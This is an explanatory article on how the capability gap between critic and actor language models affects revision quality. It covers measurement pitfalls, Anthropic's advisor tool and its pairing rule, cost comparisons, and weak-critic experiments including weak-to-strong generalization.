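# How the capability gap between critic and actor models affects revision quality

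## Actors, critics and how the effect of a critique is measured

Many AI systems based on large language models split a task between two roles. The actor does the task, such as writing a program, drafting a plan or operating software. The critic comments on the actor's work in words, and the actor then revises it. The names come from an older branch of machine learning, where a critic returns only a number. A critique in words can point to the error and suggest a change. One model can play both roles under two sets of instructions, as in Self-Refine, a widely copied method from 2023. Developers can also pair two different models.

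When the actor and critic are different models, the critic may be weaker than the actor, roughly equal or stronger. Their capability gap is the difference in how well they do the task alone. How good the critic has to be matters for cost, since strong models cost more to run, and for oversight. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the worry that models may produce proofs, plans and code that their human supervisors cannot fully verify, which would put those supervisors in the position of a weak critic.

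### One revision cycle

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, write the cycle as three function calls. The actor receives a task x and produces a draft, y₀ = G(x). The critic receives the task and the draft and produces a critique, f = C(x, y₀). The third call takes the task, draft and critique and returns a revision, yᵣ = R(x, y₀, f). The actor usually makes this call too, but Yang and colleagues sometimes give it to a different model, which they call the refiner.

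One of their tasks is to plan a morning of meetings in San Francisco, starting from the Castro at 9:00. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes. Nancy is in Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30. The draft schedules Ronald for 9:30–10:30 and Nancy for 10:50–11:20, so Ronald gets only 60 minutes and Nancy's meeting begins 25 minutes before she is free. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters caught the first error but missed the second. A critic with 32 billion parameters caught both. Moving Ronald to 9:30–10:45 and Nancy to 11:15–11:45 would fix both errors.

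Yang and colleagues count a plan as correct only if it breaks no constraints. If the actor lengthens Ronald's meeting but does not fix Nancy's, the revised plan therefore scores zero, as the draft did, even though the small critic's comment was correct. The score can also overstate the critic's contribution, because the actor may notice and fix the problem with Nancy's meeting while rewriting, even though the critic never suggested that repair. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that, in general, a better final version does not establish that the critique was useful.

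### Critique inside an agent

An agent is a language model that works in steps, each time choosing an action, such as a command or a click, and reading the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent's trajectory as the full sequence of messages in a run, including the model's output and the environment's responses. A long trajectory contains no single draft to comment on, so developers have to choose when to call the critic.

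A critique can come before an action. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026), the actor assigns a probability to every available action. If the probabilities are widely spread, or the top two are nearly tied, the system calls the critic, which returns a short diagnosis and a suggested action. The system then takes the suggested action instead of the actor's choice. Nothing has gone wrong in the environment yet, so a good critique avoids a mistake that would need undoing.

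Other systems call the critic after a step is finished. In *ProCeedRL* (2026), the critic rates the agent's latest step from 0 to 10 and explains the rating, and the agent then redoes the step. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tests two simpler responses when a critic predicts failure: undoing the last action and restoring the environment, or keeping the action and appending a warning. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls the critic every five or ten steps to give high-level guidance to a coding agent that may be looping or pursuing the wrong subgoal. The actor can also ask for help. The instructions in Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation tell it to do so before substantive work, when it is stuck and before it declares the task done.

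Critique can also come after the whole attempt has ended. In Reflexion, another method from 2023, the agent writes down what went wrong and keeps the note in memory when it starts a new attempt.

A critic's comment in the middle of a run can change everything the actor does afterward, so there is no final version unaffected by it to use for comparison. To get one, researchers have to run the same task again without the critic.

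### Three measures of a gap

The easiest measure of a model's capability is its parameter count, the number of learned values it contains, usually given in billions (B). Park and colleagues pair models from one family, Qwen2.5, at 3B, 7B and 14B, so that a 7B actor can have a weaker, an equal or a stronger critic. Size is a fair guide to ability within a family and generation, but it can mislead across generations. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* ranks models by capability for the critic's role, and its table includes Haiku 5.5, from the company's low-cost line, as a permitted advisor to the older Opus 4.6.

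A more direct measure is the solo score, which is how well each model does the task alone. Jin and colleagues compared solo scores on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their 1.7B critic solved 40% and their 8B actor solved 71.67%, a difference of 19 problems. This difference is the capability gap itself, but only for the kind of task tested.

Researchers measure a critic's skill at finding errors separately, by showing it a mixture of right and wrong work and counting how often its verdict is correct. Vasudev and colleagues trained a 0.6B and a 14B critic with the same settings to predict whether an agent's run would fail. They scored each by the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing run than to a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The small critic reached 0.936 and the large one 0.905; the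 best of three further 14B versions reached 0.927. They attribute the large critic's lower scores to narrow training data, about 4,000 examples from two benchmarks, so the result does not mean that size never helps. Their critics also output only a risk of failure, with no comments. A model that judges well can still give bad advice, so *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the two abilities separately.

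The three measures diverge most clearly when developers train a small model to criticise. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired output until it produces similar output. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned 4B and 8B models on critiques that Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, wrote of coding agents' unfinished runs. Reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own outputs and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarding a critic when the actor's revised program passes its tests. Such training does not necessarily make the critic better at writing programs. The natural control is a model of the same size without the critique training, since it separates the effect of training from the effect of adding a second model.

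### Counting repairs and breakages

Suppose an actor attempts 100 tasks and gets 60 right. A critic comments on every one, and the actor revises.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong before revision | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The revision gain is the score after revision minus the score before it, here 66 − 60 = 6 points. The recovery rate is the share of failing work that turns into success, 12 of 40 or 30%. The disruption rate is the share of successful work that turns into failure, 6 of 60 or 10%. Vasudev and colleagues connect the three. If p is the share of tasks that fail at first (some readers will expect the share that succeed), r the recovery rate and d the disruption rate, then

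gain = p·r − (1 − p)·d = 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The same gain can come from very different numbers of repairs and breakages. Repairing 6 tasks and breaking none gives 6 points, as does repairing 30 and breaking 24. The gain also depends on the starting point. At these same rates of repair and breakage, an actor that was already right on 90 of the 100 tasks would lose more than it gained. For writing and other work with no right answer, Kim and colleagues compute the gain as the change in a quality score, S(y₁) − S(y₀), so a repaired flaw and a new one can cancel out within a single text.

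Published rates need to be checked for what they are shares of. Xie and colleagues describe their repair and breakage rates as shares of the initially wrong and initially right solutions, respectively, but the figures are actually shares of all tasks. When their untrained model criticised its own programs, repairs added 2.30 percentage points to the initial success rate of 7.88% and breakages removed 1.82, which gives exactly the reported final rate of 8.36%. By the definition above, the disruption rate was therefore 1.82 out of 7.88, or 23%, rather than 1.82%.

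The effect of a critique is also harder to measure in agents, because the "before" and "after" results come from separate runs and an agent's results vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times each on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. For one agent, they estimate that five attempts would all succeed on 15.5% of tasks and that at least one would succeed on 52.9%. On the 37.4% of tasks between those two figures, the outcome varies from run to run even without a critic, so some apparent recoveries and disruptions are due to chance. Overall scores from single runs also varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings, so a two-point gain in one run is weak evidence that a critic helped. Gandhi and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the runs with and without a critic the same opening steps.

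### What a fair test needs

Even with the noise under control, the 12 repaired tasks in the table would not show that the critique caused the repairs, because a second pass may fix errors by itself. The control for this is critique-free revision, in which the actor revises its draft without any comments. Yang and colleagues include this control, and *DeFAb* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, plans its main comparison the same way, with one draft and one revision in both arms but feedback in only one.

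*RIPPLE* (2026) shows how much this control can matter. The experiment stopped a coding agent partway through a run and restarted it from the same point, with the same code, remaining turns and random seed, changing only the critique. Recovery was 62.9% with the full critique, which the agent's own model had written, and 39.8% with no critique. It was 42.0% with a generic critique of similar length and style that didn't diagnose the actual fault, and 25.6% with one that pointed in the wrong direction. The full critique therefore raised recovery by about 23 points, and nearly all of that gain came from its diagnosis of the particular fault.

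A fair test of critique and revision also has to compare them with other uses of the same amount of computation. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) notes that three rounds of critique and revision in Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, while a plain answer takes one. Mirzaei therefore compares each method with repeated sampling, which makes independent attempts and returns the most common answer. Repeated sampling is allowed as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the method generates, critiques included. On school and competition mathematics, with models of 1.5B to 7B parameters, none of the seven methods tested reliably beat repeated sampling.

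The choice of control can reverse the conclusion about whether revision helps. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave a 1.5B model up to eight retries on short programming problems. When the model saw its failed program and the test results, its solve rate was 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt. When it saw only the original problem again, its solve rate was a further 6.1 points higher, and it used about half the tokens. At 7B the two approaches were statistically tied. Revision can also beat starting afresh at an equal budget. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) compares methods at a fixed token budget on 40 problems from ALE-Bench, a programming benchmark. Revising programs using test feedback beat drawing independent programs and keeping the best by more than 100 points on the benchmark's own scale.

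A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, so equal token counts don't mean equal computation when the critic and actor differ in size. Gandhi and colleagues therefore report the combined cost in dollars. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 as critic to a 32B coding agent raised this cost from $0.05 to $0.28 per task.

Finally, many papers use pass@k as the scoring rule, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Given m recorded runs of a task, of which c succeeded, the usual estimate is 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 scores 30% at pass@1 and 92% at pass@5. The pass@5 figure helps show what a model can occasionally do. But as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, it neither predicts nor limits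 what the model would achieve after training, and a user benefits from it only if they have some way to recognise the right attempt.

Pass@k can overstate the benefit of critique especially. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Jin and colleagues' weak critic raised a 14B actor's pass@1 by 1.5 points, from 50.51% to 51.99%. The gain at pass@16 was 6.6 points, but this compared 16 chains of draft, critique and revision, which took 48 calls, with 16 plain answers. Pass@k also hides cases where the critique ruins a correct draft, because the problem still counts as solved if any other chain is right. The label "pass@1" can also be misleading. Verma's "pass@1" after eight retries counts a success on any of them, though it does so for every condition, so the conditions can still be compared.

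### Four views of the gap

Anthropic requires the critic in its advisor tool to be at least as capable as the actor. Jin and colleagues argue that a weaker critic is enough because it only has to give a direction that does not mislead, which is easier than solving the task. Their argument relies on the generator–verifier gap, the difference between how well a model can judge answers and how well it can produce them. Kim and colleagues argue that training the critic for its particular actor matters more than making it larger. Yang and colleagues argue that the actor's ability to revise limits revision quality, and that a better critic does little to improve that ability.

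## The view that a critic should be at least as capable as the actor

Almost any critic may catch an actor's slips, such as a miscopied number. The argument for a strong critic starts from errors that come from something the actor does not know or cannot work out. A critic with the same weakness is likely to accept the faulty step as reasonable. In the meeting-planning example above, the 0.6B critic missed an error that the 32B critic caught.

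A weak critic can also do harm. It may object to a correct step, and an actor that follows the feedback may then replace good work with bad. A more capable actor has more good work to lose this way. Actors do follow bad advice. In the RIPPLE experiment, the coding agent did worse with a critique that pointed in the wrong direction than with no critique. The experiment does not show how often a weak critic would give such advice.

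Both worries predate today's agents. Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A year later, Zhang and colleagues reached a related conclusion in "Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning", where a verifier is a model that judges whether an answer is right. A coding agent in 2026, however, runs its program and reads the error messages, so even a critic no stronger than the actor has outside evidence to work with. In RIPPLE, the helpful critiques came from the agent's own model. The early results may still hold where nothing outside the model can show that an answer is wrong.

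### How an actor calls Anthropic's advisor

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a product around this view in April 2026. Its advisor tool pairs a cheaper actor, called the executor, with a critic, called the advisor. The executor runs the whole job and consults the advisor, a larger model, when it needs help. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) presents this as the reverse of a common design, in which a large model splits up a job and hands the pieces to small ones. Anthropic's model lines are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, in rising order of price and roughly of capability.

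A developer adds the advisor to the actor's list of tools and names the model that will serve as critic. The actor then decides when to call the advisor. Anthropic's servers ignore anything the actor writes in the call and send the critic the actor's full transcript: the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, every earlier turn and tool result, and any text the actor has produced so far in the current turn. The critic reads this under separate instructions from Anthropic and writes its advice. The server removes the critic's reasoning and passes only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens, to the actor, which then continues.

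If a weak actor has to write its own question, it may leave out the detail it misunderstood, which makes a strong critic's help less useful. Sending the critic the whole transcript avoids this problem. At OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many firms' models, actors instead call the critic with a prompt, as Rogers explains in *Advisor*.

Anthropic's critic has no tools, so it cannot open files, run tests or search the web, and it sees only what the actor has already looked at. If the actor never opened the file that contains the fault, even a stronger critic can at best suggest opening it. A model's solo score on agent tasks, which it earns with tools, may therefore overstate how much it can contribute as a critic without them.

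Much of the advice is a plan. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, a user wants a Go program that shares jobs among several workers and shuts down cleanly. Before writing any code, the actor calls the critic, which replies that the tricky part is finishing the jobs already under way and gives the order in which to close things down. The actor then writes the program. Since there was no draft to revise, there is no revision gain to measure. Anthropic also recommends a call near the end of difficult tasks, once the files and test results are in the transcript, which resembles the cycle of draft, critique and revision. But in its suggested instructions for the actor, Anthropic says that most of the value comes from the first call.

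### The pairing rule

The critic must be at least as capable as the actor, and no weaker than Sonnet 4.6. If a developer requests a pair that breaks this rule, the request fails with an error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, instead lets the actor continue without the critic. Haiku 4.5 can only serve as the actor.

Claude Code allows a critic of the same rank as the actor, and Anthropic recommends some such pairs. It suggests a second Opus for high-stakes tasks, where an independent check matters more than cost, and a second Sonnet as a cheaper way to catch routine oversights. A second copy reads the transcript fresh and may notice a slip such as a skipped step, but it is less suited to correcting failures of understanding because it has no knowledge that the first copy lacked. The ranks are fairly broad, so Claude Code accepts Opus 5 as a critic for the newer Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1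 is at the top of the ranking, so in Claude Code it can only consult another Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's suggested instructions for the actor make the critic's quality especially important. Under them, the actor should give the advice serious weight and should not treat a pass on its own test as a sign that the advice is wrong. It may depart from the advice if a recommended step fails in practice or if a source, such as a file, contradicts a specific claim. If its findings conflict with the advice, it should call the critic again and describe the conflict. This much deference helps only when the critic is usually right, because the actor would often adopt a weak critic's mistakes.

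No technical obstacle forces the rule on Anthropic. On OpenRouter, Rogers writes, any model can advise any other, including one from a different company.

### What the critic added

At launch, Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as actors, with Opus 4.6 as the critic. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software-repair problems in nine programming languages, the critic raised Sonnet's score by 2.7 percentage points, or about eight problems, while the cost per task fell by 11.9%. Anthropic averaged these results over five trials. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, the critic raised Haiku's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. Sonnet also scored higher with the critic than alone on BrowseComp and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, again at a lower cost per task.

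The seller ran these tests on its own product, and the SWE-bench comparison changed other settings besides adding the critic. Sonnet alone ran with adaptive thinking, which lets the model choose how much to reason before it acts. Sonnet with the critic ran with thinking turned off and with Anthropic's suggested instructions for coding. Turning thinking off saves tokens with or without a critic, so part of the 11.9% saving may not come from the advice. The changes could also have raised or lowered the 2.7-point gain, since turning thinking off probably hurt the actor, while the new instructions may have helped it, for instance by having it look around before writing. A third run with thinking off, similar instructions and no critic would separate the effects of these changes from the critic's.

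Haiku's result on BrowseComp is cleaner because both runs had thinking off and Haiku did not receive the suggested coding instructions. With one attempt at each of 1,266 problems, Haiku answered about 270 more correctly with the critic than without it, far more than chance would produce. It is less clear how the critic helped. Opus could not search the web, but it could read everything Haiku had found, and it may sometimes have worked out the answer and told Haiku. In those cases the score reflects Opus's skill at the task more than its skill at criticism. A critic weaker than its actor could seldom help in this way, so any test that lets critics hand over answers favors strong ones.

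People outside Anthropic cannot easily test this view by reading the critic's advice. When the newest Opus model is the critic, Anthropic encrypts its advice, and only the actor receives the readable text. A developer looking at a failed run then cannot tell whether the actor ignored good advice or followed bad advice. Opus 4.8 still returns readable advice.

Newer models show the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as critic came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, at 63% of the price. In the podcast episode *The Open-Weight 2.8-Trillion Parameter Competing at the Frontier*, Krohn gives more detailed figures from Anthropic's developer team. Over 482 tasks, Sonnet 5 alone solved about 75% at $0.75 per task, the pair solved 84% at $1.40, and Fable 5 alone solved 92% at a little over $2. The actor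 consulted the critic about once per task, which closed roughly half of the 17-point gap between the two models but still left the pair below what the critic could solve alone.

Anthropic also states that the benefit shrinks as the actor's own capability approaches the critic's. The launch results are consistent with this, since Haiku gained far more than Sonnet, although the two gains were measured on different benchmarks. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since a stronger actor has fewer failures to fix. Haiku alone failed on 80.3% of the BrowseComp problems. If the critic never turned a right answer into a wrong one, it fixed about 27% of those failures. At the same rate, an actor that failed on only 25% of problems would gain less than 7 points. A smaller gain for a stronger actor therefore does not prove that the critic's advice has become less useful to it.

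### When the actor asks

A strong critic helps only if the actor calls it, and Anthropic found that actors tend to do so too rarely, particularly on coding tasks. The company tried inserting a short reminder before the actor's second turn if the actor had not yet consulted the critic. The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's.

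Anthropic then gave Haiku a stricter instruction, requiring it to consult the critic before its first change to a file. Haiku's pass rate on a coding benchmark rose by about 7.5 points. But on 1,266 web-browsing questions, nearly the same instruction lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

An early call can hurt because the critic knows only what the actor has found so far. On tasks where the actor would normally have waited until at least the seventh turn, the reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. According to Anthropic, an early, poorly informed consultation can replace a better one later. The reminder changed when the actor asked for advice without changing the critic's ability, yet scores moved by as much as they did when Sonnet 4.6 first gained a critic on SWE-bench Multilingual.

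Opus actors had a similar problem. A stricter instruction raised their pass rate by 7 to 10 points on tasks where they had been calling the critic too little, but it also led to needless calls on tasks whose first step required no planning. The two effects roughly cancelled out over a mixed set of tasks. A critic could therefore help even a strong actor on some tasks, but the actor did not reliably call it on the right ones.

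### Whether the stronger model should just do the task

A developer with access to a critic that is better than the actor could give that model the whole task. Those who favour pairing the two models reply that it costs less, because the critic writes a short piece of advice while the actor makes the tool calls and writes the code at a lower price per token. In August 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 5, $10 for Sonnet 5 and $5 for Haiku 4.5, according to the price list in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026).

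On long tasks the saving can be smaller than those prices suggest, because reading the transcript is also billed at the critic's rate. An Opus 5 critic costs $0.04 to write 1,600 tokens, including its reasoning. At the list price of $5 per million input tokens, reading 8,000 tokens costs another $0.04, and reading a transcript of 100,000 tokens costs $0.50. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface can store the transcript between calls and pay less to reread it, which breaks even at about three calls. They can also cap the critic's output. In Anthropic's test on hard reasoning problems, a 2,048-token limit made the output about seven times shorter with no detectable loss of quality, though with only 40 runs per setting a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

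Lehrburger, who works at Anthropic, compared pairs with single models on the same task. An agent had to judge ten car-insurance claims for a fictional insurer and approve each one, deny it, send it to a supervisor or refer it to the fraud unit. The critic was Opus 5. "Effort" in the table is a setting that controls how much a model reasons and how many tools it uses.

| Setup | Correct out of 10, in each of two trials | Average cost per claim |
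|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 7, 4 | $0.019 |
| Haiku 4.5 with critic | 9, 7 | $0.111 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, alone | 9, 8 | $0.050 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with critic | 8, 8 | $0.063 |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort, alone | 10, 10 | $0.050 |
| Opus 5, low effort, alone | 10, 10 | $0.121 |

The critic helped Haiku but not Sonnet. Haiku with a critic cost more than twice as much as Sonnet at medium effort, which got every claim right by itself. For one cent more per claim, the developer could have used Opus at low effort for the whole job, also without a mistake. Ten claims and two trials are very few, as the swing in Haiku's solo score from 7 to 4 shows. Lehrburger recommends about fifty cases and five trials before making a real decision.

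The actors got claims right when they consulted Opus, and the ones they missed were borderline cases that they decided without asking. Lehrburger's explanation is that, for a weak model, recognising a hard case "demands the very judgment it's missing". The argument against weak critics therefore applies to the actor too, because a model has to criticise its own work to know when to ask, and a weak model does that badly. Lehrburger suggests triggering the consultation from outside the model, for example whenever a payout exceeds a threshold or a fraud score falls within a certain band.

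Anthropic's general advice to developers also supports the objection. Anthropic recommends starting with the most capable model available, because such a model often needs fewer turns and less thinking and can cost less per task despite its higher price per token. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort on CursorBench 3.2, for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from a lower price for rereading stored text, but at equal prices it would still have been about 40%.

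The cost argument therefore holds for some tasks and fails for others. It is most plausible for long jobs with mostly routine steps, where one good plan prevents many wasted steps, as in the SWE-bench Pro figures. It is weakest for short tasks and those where every step needs the stronger model's full ability, and Anthropic calls the tool a poor fit for such work. The company advises developers to test the weaker model alone, the stronger model alone, and the two together.

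### The missing comparison with a weaker critic

That advice leaves out a fourth arrangement, in which the critic is weaker than the actor. Anthropic's tests either compare an actor that has a strong critic with one that has none, or vary when the actor calls the critic. None of them includes a weaker critic, so they cannot show that one would have done worse. The pairing rule is a product decision, and Anthropic may have had reasons for it besides quality, such as keeping the choice simple for customers.

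*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) directly reports a critic that was too small, though in a different kind of system. Companies that sell the strongest models often hide the reasoning behind an answer, so Wang set out to generate substitute reasoning that could be used to train other models. Wang trained a generator to produce reasoning that might lead to a given answer, and a critic to tell this invented reasoning from real reasoning by a Qwen model. The generator then learned from the critic's verdicts.

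Wang had assumed that a smaller model could judge a larger one. Within a few hundred training steps, the small critic had learned shortcuts, features that separated the two kinds of text without capturing what made the reasoning realistic. It scored well on unseen examples but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang concluded that a smaller model cannot judge a larger one in this role and made the critic at least as large as the generator.

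The episode is a reason not to trust a critic on accuracy alone, since this one failed despite good test scores. It is much weaker evidence about revision, because Wang's critic classified reasoning as real or generated and never commented on a draft or suggested changes. The generator also trained repeatedly against the critic's verdicts, which exposes a shallow standard far more than a single round of comments would. Wang gives no sizes or scores for the failed critic, so readers can't tell how small was too small or whether different training would have prevented the failure.

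A fair test of the view would keep the actor, its instructions and the timing of the calls fixed, and vary only the critic, using critics weaker than, equal to and stronger than the actor. It would also record when a critic simply supplied the answer. Jin and colleagues' experiments, in which weak critics helped stronger actors, count against the strictest form of the view. Gandhi and colleagues' small trained critics suggest that training might make up for a critic's smaller size.

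## The view that a weaker critic is enough because criticising is easier than solving

Jin and colleagues ask much less of a critic than Anthropic does. In their view, the critic need not find every error or plan the repair. It can simply remark that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking, because the stronger actor has the knowledge to act on the remark. They compare this with how people already use AI systems, where a user who doesn't know the solution can often still give feedback that leads to a better answer.

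Suppose the task is to count the triangles with whole-number sides and a perimeter of 12. The actor lists every way of splitting 12 into three whole numbers and answers 12. A weak critic may be unable to do the count, but it only has to compare the list with the word "triangles" in the question to find that 1, 1 and 10 don't form one. It can then suggest checking the other sets. The actor applies the rule that the two shorter sides must add up to more than the longest, and keeps three sets: 2, 5, 5; 3, 4, 5; and 4, 4, 4.

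### Labels and directions

Earlier research mostly asked weak models for the answers themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models smarter than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

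PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score).

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Strong students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

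One reason for the shortfall is that the strong student models copied their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% when the student and supervisor differed most in size.

Learning from weak labels is still an open problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 0.23 of the performance gap. A team of Claude agents then found methods that recovered 0.97. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within the noise. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead tries to learn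 which of the weak model's labels to trust.

Jin and colleagues do not use labels. A student trained on labels learns to reproduce the wrong ones too, whereas an actor that receives a critique still produces the answer itself and can reject a bad suggestion.

### Weak critics with frozen actors

Jin and colleagues first tested the idea without changing any model's weights. The 3.8B-parameter Phi-4-mini criticised the 14B Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on the 60 AIME problems.

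For the Phi-4 pair, they also tested how much critique quality matters by reusing critiques. For each question, they picked one critique from the existing chains of draft, critique and revision, and gave it to the actor with every draft. The "best" critique came from a chain where a wrong draft became right, the "worst" from one where a right draft became wrong, and the "random" one from any chain.

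| Test | Condition | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Actor alone | 50.51 | 83.84 |
| | Critique of each draft | 51.99 | 90.40 |
| | Best critique, reused | 51.52 | 92.42 |
| | Random critique, reused | 51.99 | 87.37 |
| | Worst critique, reused | 51.52 | 83.33 |
| IFEval | Actor alone | 61.61 | 77.82 |
| | Critique of each draft | 72.11 | 90.76 |
| | Best critique, reused | 73.81 | 90.94 |
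| | Random critique, reused | 71.29 | 88.54 |
| | Worst critique, reused | 68.29 | 87.99 |
| AIME | Actor alone | 71.67 | 86.67 |
| | Critic alone | 40.00 | 73.33 |
| | Critique of each draft | 75.00 | 90.00 |

The pass@1 gains on GPQA Diamond and AIME are small enough to arise easily by chance. The 1.5-point gain on GPQA Diamond is about three of its 198 questions, and the AIME gain is two problems. The gain on IFEval is much larger, at 10.5 points, and IFEval is the test where the typical flaw is a missed constraint, as in the triangle example. However, Jin and colleagues give the critic's solo score only for AIME, so the only evidence that the critic is weaker on IFEval is its size.

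The larger pass@16 gains shrink when both methods get the same number of actor calls, so that eight chains are compared with 16 plain answers. On GPQA Diamond, eight chains solved 86.36% of questions and 16 plain answers solved 83.84%, a small advantage for critique. With half as many calls, plain answers did better, with eight solving 81.31% and four chains solving 77.27%. On AIME, 16 plain answers solved one more problem than eight chains. Critique won clearly at every budget only on IFEval.

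### How much the critique contributed

On IFEval, the actor scored 87.99% at pass@16 even with the worst critiques, about ten points higher than it scored alone. Critiques written for each draft added less than three more points. This suggests that much of the gain came from giving the actor a second look at the instructions. The evidence isn't conclusive because some questions have no chain in which a right draft became wrong, so not every "worst" critique was harmful. Even a poor critique may also prompt the actor to reread the question.

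On GPQA Diamond, the content of the critique seems to matter more. The best and worst critiques led to scores nine points apart at pass@16. At pass@4, the actor scored 68.18% with the worst critique and 74.75% with no critique. Part of that loss may come from applying the same critique to every draft, which makes the revisions more alike and so tends to lower pass@k.

The "best" condition also requires the answer key, because only the key shows which critique turned a wrong answer into a right one. A supervisor that can't solve the problem couldn't choose critiques this way. This selection method also fails to separate useful guidance from lucky guesses. GPQA questions are multiple choice, so a critic that only names an option would get credit whenever that option is right.

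At pass@1, the best, random and worst conditions should differ only by sampling noise, because with a single chain there is only one critique to choose. On IFEval, however, their scores range from 68.29% to 73.81%. Either Jin and colleagues drew the critiques from more chains than their description implies, or the score varies by several points between runs.

The experiment does not include revision without a critique, which would show how much revision alone contributes. Kim and colleagues ran this control on a writing benchmark, where an 8B model revised its own drafts. Revision without a critique raised the average score by 0.97 points. A fixed, general critique raised it by 1.01, and a critique of some other text raised it by 0.55. A critique of the actual draft, from an 8B critic trained for the purpose, raised it by 2.78, so revision without a critique achieved about a third of that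 gain. Yang and colleagues found that even a 0.6B critic could beat revision without a critique.

A strong actor may need little help to find a fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant a fault in good responses, for example by swapping cause and effect. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the cases when asked to improve the response without being told about the fault, and 95.6% when given feedback about it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% without the feedback and 77.9% with it. The model that planted the fault also wrote the feedback, so these gains show how much a critic can add when it already knows the fault.

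Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used complaints from real conversations, which are closer to what the kind of user Jin and colleagues have in mind would say. Feedback raised the share of Gemini's revisions judged to have dealt with the complaint from 70% to 89%. However, a model made these judgements, and for the real conversations they agreed only weakly with a human check. An actor that never saw the complaint also had to guess what the user wanted.

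Jin and colleagues' inference tests also lack an equal or stronger critic. They can show that a weak critic helps, but not that it is enough, because a better critic might have helped far more. Anthropic's tests have the opposite problem because they include no weaker critic. Kim and colleagues come closer to the needed comparison. When a 32B actor revised its own writing, replacing an 8B critic with a 32B one increased the gain by only 0.017 on a ten-point scale. That fits the view that a weaker critic is enough, but the difference would also be small if neither critic contributed much.

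### Training the actor to work without the critic

Calling a critic on every task takes a lot of compute, so Jin and colleagues also train the actor to behave as if it had received the critique. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions, and the teacher is usually stronger. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for instance, a 4B model criticises and teaches models of 1.7B and 0.6B. Jin and colleagues instead use the actor as its own teacher, showing the weak critic's comment to the teacher but not to the student. They call the method on-policy critique distillation, where "on-policy" means that the training text comes from the current actor.

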